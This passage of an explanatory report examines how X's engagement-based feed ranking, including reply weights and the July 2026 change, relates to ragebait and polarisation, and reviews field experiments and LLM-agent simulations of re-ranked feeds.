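| 13.5 (published in 2023) | 0.285 | 0.415 |
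| 5 (published in August 2026) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 20 (August 2026, for posts by mutual followers) | 0.35 | 0.61 |

The disliked post ranks higher whenever a reply has a weight above 7, even though the user is 15 times as likely to like the other one. If she replies, the model has another example of her replying to such a post, and it may predict a higher chance of a reply next time. Epstein and colleagues propose that this loop explains their results, with users arguing with posts that offend them and the algorithm then predicting more replies and showing them more such posts.

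She could break the loop by pressing "not interested" instead of replying. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of X's public code by a user named Mick, gives that action a weight of −43.2 in August 2026. If X predicts a 1% chance that she will press it, the post's score falls by 0.43, which is enough to put the disliked post below the other in both of the 2026 rows. The loop therefore depends on users who reply to posts they dislike but rarely tell X that they don't want such posts.

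Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism causally. They also had few replies to analyse. They matched value scores to 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of these were replies, there were only about 65, too few to say much about a difference between the parties.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain this way. Replies by Democrats had a correlation of −0.07 with their values, so a feed based entirely on those replies would be close to neutral, but the values X promoted had a correlation of −0.23. Other people's behaviour may account for some of the gap. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts with the most engagement from all users matched participants' values less well than the posts participants liked and reposted themselves, and suited Republicans better than Democrats. If the model learns partly from overall popularity, Democrats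 could get more posts they dislike without replying to any.

The weights in use during the study may also have differed from the published ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms often change such weights and that Twitter had already updated its file once, soon after releasing the code.

### What X changed in July 2026

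X did not answer a request for comment on the study, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied in a post on 18 August that the finding was out of date. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, posts that provoke people into responding. He wrote that X had given the predictor "a 15x boost" for posts by friends in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

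According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code X released in August, X adds 15 to the usual weight of 5 for a likely reply. This makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. The bonus applies only to original posts by people who follow the user back.

The change could still reduce ragebait, because it moves friends' posts up and strangers' posts down. But it doesn't distinguish a friendly reply from an angry one. In the example, if both posts come from mutual followers, the bonus puts the disliked post back on top. Someone who argues with an uncle about politics might therefore see more of his posts.

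There seems to be no independent measurement of ragebait before and after the change. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports one user's count, in which accounts the user followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items in the For You feed after the change, up from 27%. This supports the claim that X now shows more posts from familiar people, at least in one feed, but it does not show how many of those posts provoke anger. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* includes the reporter's comment that their own feed suggested ragebait had not declined, which is equally anecdotal.

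A check would be harder now because X has kept changing the system. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that in October Musk announced two changes intended to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. By early December, according to Mick, the code also looked for labels on posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, such posts get no points for predicted replies, but the public code doesn't include the switch that would confirm this.

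### What users say they want

Economists usually infer what people want from what they do, which they call revealed preferences. Engagement ranking works on the same principle. Stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, can be unreliable because people may give answers that sound good or that they don't act on. But a reply is also a poor guide to what someone wants, because it can mean interest or annoyance.

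Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected both kinds of evidence. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and gathered the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these roughly 20 posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. They rated the emotions each post expressed and the emotions it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also rated how partisan the post was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

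The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more often hostile, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They left readers feeling worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). All four differences are statistically significant, and labels by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for partisanship and hostility.

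Overall, the ranking did slightly better than chronological order at showing people what they said they wanted, but it did worse for political posts. Both feeds covered the same period, and the chronological feed was based on the accounts each person followed, so following angry accounts does not fully explain the extra anger in the ranked feed. However, the ranked feed could also include posts from accounts they didn't follow, and the study measured reactions to single posts, not lasting attitudes. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

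Users can agree with hostile posts. A liberal reader, for example, may agree with a liberal post that insults conservatives. So even if a feed is more hostile, we can't tell from that whether the feed's posts come from the user's own side or the other one.

#### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on the ratings. Each post scored 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them. The ten highest-scoring posts made up the new feed, with ties broken at random.

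This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. Asking people what they want therefore made the feed both calmer and more like-minded. The study detected no difference between the two feeds in how their posts made readers feel about the two sides.

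This result complicates efforts to fix feeds by giving users what they say they want. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's stated values, and Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers".

The result may depend on the small pool of 20 posts. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so the pool may have held few civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed. The result also changed when Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile ones. Hostile posts then became much rarer, without any increase in like-minded ones. Ties are unavoidable with only three possible scores for 20 posts, so a platform can reduce hostility somewhat without overriding anyone's stated wishes.

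Platforms already use some stated preferences, through surveys and buttons such as "show less". Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help to keep users. Experiments in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* support this. People were more likely to choose what an algorithm recommended if it aimed at what they actually wanted, but they were more inclined to return to a service that aimed at what they ideally wanted. But platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, and in Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the engagement-based feed than on the chronological one.

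### What likes and replies would do to beliefs

Likes and reposts favour posts that users agree with, as do users' stated preferences about political posts. Replies are at best neutral, and those from Democrats in Epstein's sample leaned slightly towards conflict. How this affects users' beliefs depends on how they respond to reading posts they disagree with.

In this invented example, a user reads ten political posts and adds up their arguments. The total measures how strongly the user holds their existing view. Each post they agree with adds 1. A post they disagree with subtracts 1 if it persuades them, changes nothing if it only angers them, and adds 0.5 if it pushes them further towards that view. The feeds below differ only in their mix of posts.

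| Feed | Posts persuade | Posts only anger | Posts repel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by likes: 8 agreeable, 2 disagreeable | +6 | +8 | +9 |
| Chronological: 6 agreeable, 4 disagreeable | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| Ranked by replies: 4 agreeable, 6 disagreeable | −2 | +4 | +7 |

The feed ranked by likes produces the most extreme belief in every column, even when disagreeable posts repel. The feed ranked by replies would be worse only if a disagreeable post pushed the user further towards the extreme than an agreeable post does. That seems unlikely for most people, because the Dutch experiments by Keijzer and colleagues found only weak signs of repulsion. It is more plausible for someone who already knows every argument for their own side. Agreeable posts would then add nothing, so any repulsion would make the reply-ranked feed more radicalising.

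Anger matters more for affective polarisation. A user may come to dislike people who keep insulting her in her feed, even if her position on taxes never changes. Milli and colleagues found a similar reaction immediately after single posts, but in the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of X's algorithm had no measurable effect on hostility between the parties.

X's July change may trade one of these outcomes for the other. If people who follow each other mostly share political views, giving more weight to replies between them would show users fewer posts that make them angry and more that they already agree with. This would move the feed from the bottom row of the table towards the top one.

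## Re-ranked feeds that lowered hostility between parties

A feed can change how people feel about the other party by showing them fewer hostile posts, although switching X's algorithm on or off did not measurably change hostility between the parties. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved most hostile posts out of sight for a week. Users then felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger experiment on three platforms also reduced hostility slightly.

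### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Piccardi and colleagues did not need X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts on its way to their For You feed. A small classifier picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 checked each of these for eight features:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- reluctance to have any contact with them
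- distrust of people in general
- dismissal of facts that favour the other side
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for partisan violence

A post with at least four of these traits counted as hostile. For example, a post might express contempt for the other party's voters, urge readers to cut them off, reject any compromise and dismiss an official statistic because it helped the other side. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile by this measure, or roughly a tenth of everything they saw.

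The team ran two experiments at the same time in the summer of 2024 with American Democrats and Republicans, who received $20 each. In one, the extension moved all hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts, about one for every 30 in the feed. It took these from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed as they were. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, and the treatment ran for the next seven.

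| Difference from the control group (95% interval) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveys in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger (0 to 100), surveys in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

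In the final survey, which participants took the day after the experiment, the effects were only just statistically significant, and the changes in anger were no longer detectable. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is not known whether the changes in warmth last.

The two treatments had effects of about the same size, although the first changed the number of hostile posts people saw four times as much. The similarity could be due to chance, as the margins of error are wide. But the posts added in the second experiment came from the 100 most hostile available, and X had recommended them to people with the same leaning, so many probably attacked the other party. The experiment may therefore have made feeds both more hostile and more agreeable, and it can't show how much each change contributed.

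*Science* published the study in November 2025, and an expert reaction from Science Media Centre Spain says it directly challenges the 2020 chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram. The results are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The chronological feed reduced incivility on Facebook but increased political content, so its effects may have cancelled out. Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources regardless of tone, and could rule out only effects of about 3.6 points or more on the warmth gap, so they could easily have missed a two-point change.

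### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested several ways of changing feeds at once, on Facebook, Reddit and X. Its 9,386 American participants used a browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025. About 2,700 of them kept the platforms' ordinary rankings, and each of the five alternative rankers had between 1,300 and 1,450 users:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if software rated them highly for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity.
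- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, but also moved items down for fearmongering, stereotypes, outrage, insults and threats.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced all posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
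- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

The second ranker's formula was

score = bridging − ½ · manipulation − ½ · toxicity

where manipulation covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage. Suppose a moving personal story ends with an attack on the other party, and scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.3 for toxicity. A drier post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranker puts the story on top, but the second puts the drier post on top, with 0.30 against 0.20.

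The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance: affective polarisation, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other side, news knowledge, well-being, negative emotions, meaningful connections on the platforms, other experiences there and use of the platforms. They later merged meaningful connections and other experiences into one index, based on whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen content that was bad for the world.

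In the table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, and the other columns show changes in active minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Affective polarisation | User experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
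| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarisation index combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends in it. The warmth gap alone fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a change significant only at the 10% level. Participants felt slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, about equally, but neither change was significant on its own. A ranker could therefore narrow the gap partly by making people like their own party less.

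The evidence for the overall reduction is moderate. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would not survive a strict correction for ten outcomes. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they shared one control group, so their results are not independent. The differences between the rankers are also uncertain. For example, the two bridging rankers were not statistically distinguishable, so the experiment does not establish that pushing toxic posts down is necessary.

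The other outcomes did not measurably change, apart from users' experience on the platforms and the time they spent there. The overall estimates for support for violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy, knowledge and well-being were all within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The estimate for polarisation was also that small, and the researchers could detect the change only because they measured polarisation more precisely. The margin of error for news knowledge, for instance, was about four times as wide. A secondary outcome, trust in people generally, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

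The experiment lasted about six months, but the attitude results cover a shorter period. Three of the rankers started in October, and participants answered follow-up surveys just before the November election and again in January. The estimates therefore combine answers given after about one month with answers given after three or four months. Both intervals are much longer than the one week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

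### Political posts that both parties would like

Diverse Approval comes closest to a test of what happens when a platform stops tailoring political posts to the user. It works like bridging-based ranking but uses predicted approval instead of votes. The language model GPT-4o-mini predicted how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both, and the ranker favoured posts whose lower score was higher. A post with scores of 5 and 2 would fail, while one with a 4 for both parties would do well.

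Users of all political views got replacement posts from the same pool. If the ranker worked as intended, it removed most of the bias towards agreeable political posts in the main feed. Yet its estimated effect on affective polarisation, −0.011 standard deviations, was the smallest of the five and not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that agreeable-item bias has no effect on hostility. The margin of error was about 0.035, so the true effect could be a reduction as large as those from the two most successful rankers, or a small increase. The researchers had not systematically validated the model's ratings, so some of the posts may have appealed to only one side. The ranker also did not change the comments, and its users spent about 17% less time on X, which reduced their exposure to the new posts.

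Add News could also make a feed less skewed towards agreeable items, because it drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from the centre. Suppose a liberal's feed has 20 political posts, 14 of them liberal. If the ranker adds 15 news posts, about four of them from liberal outlets, the liberal share falls from 70% to about 51%. But the ranker matched news to what people had already been reading and did not try to preserve the balance for each person, so some of the slant may have returned.

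Add News had an effect of −0.044 standard deviations, close in size to the 0.03 that Levy found when he offered people opposing outlets. But Add News changed both the reliability and the slant of posts, so its result cannot show which of the two mattered.

### Hostility and agreement

Most of these interventions changed the hostility or source of the posts users saw, without targeting whether those posts agreed with the user. Suppose 70 of the 100 political posts in a feed agree with the user, and 30% of the posts on each side are hostile. If a ranker removes every hostile post, 49 posts that agree with the user and 21 that disagree remain, so 70% of the feed's political posts still agree with the user.

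A feed that ranks hostile posts lower could reduce affective polarisation (dislike between parties) without changing how extreme people's beliefs are. In the argument models, a calm argument counts as much as an angry one, so a reader who adds up arguments would keep becoming more extreme. Calm arguments might even be more persuasive. But the feed could also make beliefs less extreme if hostile posts contain the arguments that push people furthest.

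Neither experiment shows whether rankers that reduce hostility also make beliefs less extreme, because both measured feelings towards the parties rather than positions on issues. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did record participants' positions on nine issues at the start, and Challenging Stereotypes used them to choose posts, but a change in those positions was not a registered outcome. Asking the same questions again later could have shown whether beliefs became less extreme.

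### Letting readers set the slant

A platform could let people adjust their ranking instead of choosing a better one for them. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* describes a test of this with 102 American users in late 2021. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also see what the system had inferred about their interests and politics, and correct it with sliders for 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration.

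The recommender scored each article as

score = λ · predicted chance of an upvote + (1 − λ) · (topic match + stance match) / 2

Suppose λ is 0.5 and an article on immigration has a 60% predicted chance of an upvote, a topic match of 0.8 and a stance match of −0.4. Its score is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. If the user moves the stance slider so that the match becomes +0.4, the score rises to 0.60 at once. The system would need many clicks to learn the same preference from votes alone.

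The sliders' effect depended on which articles people were shown first. People with sliders were more likely than those without to steer towards milder articles if their first recommendations were extreme, and somewhat more likely to steer towards extreme articles if their first recommendations were milder. The researchers suggest that users have a preferred level of extremeness and that sliders help them reach it.

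Political diversity fell in both groups. This can happen even when a feed becomes more moderate, because a mix of far-left and far-right articles is more diverse than a feed of only centrist ones. People with sliders became more aware that their recommendations lacked diversity, but that does not mean they wanted more of it. The study measured what the system recommended, not what users believed afterwards. Each group had about 50 people, and each comparison by starting point had fewer, so the results only suggest that control suits different people in different ways.

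### Predicting results with language-model agents

Field experiments are slow and expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which rankers are worth testing. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tried to find this out with 13,835 simulated X users. Each simulated user ran on GPT-4o-mini and had an age, gender and level of education. At each of 20 steps, it received 40 real posts and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and whom to follow.

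Li and colleagues compared four ways of getting people to engage with reliable news:

| Change to the feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 8% |
| Two added, apparently from celebrities | 0.35 | 15% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.62 | 41% |

The researchers compared the simulation's results for added news with a field experiment in which people had received more news. Attention increased in both, by roughly the same amount for each extra percentage point of news in the feed. However, the field experiment measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

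The prediction that the position of news posts matters far more than their number had no human benchmark. Moving the two news posts to the top multiplied the agents' engagement with news by about seven. If the position bias that D'Ignazi and colleagues measured in people held across 40 posts, the same move would only roughly triple clicks. The agents also processed the whole feed at once, whereas people scroll and stop, so people may respond to position differently.

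The simulation did not measure polarisation. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Add News reduced affective polarisation and worsened people's experience without detectably improving their knowledge of the news. Counting simulated likes would not have predicted any of these results. Li and colleagues recommend using agents to narrow down ideas before testing them on people. This is sensible as long as the ideas concern engagement, but the researchers do not yet have evidence that agents can predict changes in feelings or beliefs.

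### Small effects on paid volunteers

Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-point effect to about three years of change in American affective polarisation, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team compares its 1.5-point effect to about two and a half years. These comparisons make the effects sound large because feelings change slowly from year to year. A fall of 1.5 points in a gap of 40 is a reduction of less than 4%. The two-point effect is a change only in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5-point effect is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties, so their similarity is weaker evidence of a successful replication than it looks.

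The Prosocial Ranking Challenge predicts larger effects if platforms adopted such rankers for everyone. Its browser extension worked only on computers, while most people mainly use social media on their phones. If participants did half their scrolling on a phone and the effect grew in proportion, covering phones too would double it to about 0.05 standard deviations, which is still small. Users might also start writing less hostile posts, which experiments on individual users can't measure.

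Participants may not be typical users either. More than 255,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and fewer than 4% ended up in the sample. They received $5 for each of two follow-up surveys, and only 3,739 people completed the last one. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparison is fair. But people who let researchers alter their feeds for months may care less about those feeds than others do. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded about a quarter of the people they screened for having too little politics in their feeds, and a calmer ranking would presumably affect those users less.

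### Would platforms adopt these rankers?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team argues that less polarising feeds need not conflict with a platform's business, mainly because participants spent more time on X. However, the published averages for time on each platform are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five rankers gives an increase on X of about 0.13 minutes a day, rather than the published 0.32, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

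Facebook would have more reason to hesitate, because four of the five rankers reduced its estimated use. The published average loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7% of the time participants spent there on their computers. The rankers changed all three platforms at once, so some of the extra time on X may have come from people who left Facebook or Reddit. X might gain less if it were the only platform to change its ranking.

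The evidence about engagement from Piccardi and colleagues' experiment is also mixed. In the 2024 version of the paper, they found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so a platform might lose little engagement by replacing them with calmer political ones. It would lose more by replacing them with posts about other subjects, which got less engagement.

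A platform would also have to defend its definition of hostility. By Piccardi and colleagues' measure, 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds were hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds, so a neutral rule would demote slightly more of what Republicans see. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, that the researchers moved hostile posts down instead of deleting them partly to avoid concerns about censorship. But when people see 91% fewer of these posts, those who wrote them may still have that concern.

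In their Bluesky experiment, Brady and colleagues tested a less intrusive option alongside the engagement-based and chronological feeds: a feed that reduced the influence of politically extreme users who post heavily. It did not select for a range of political views, according to Kellogg Insight. Northwestern University (2026) reports that it reduced people's exposure to toxic posts over two months while they enjoyed the platform as much as before. Such a feed would counteract the extra influence that D'Ignazi and colleagues found very active partisans had in their news rankings, and a platform could defend it as giving ordinary users a fairer share of attention.
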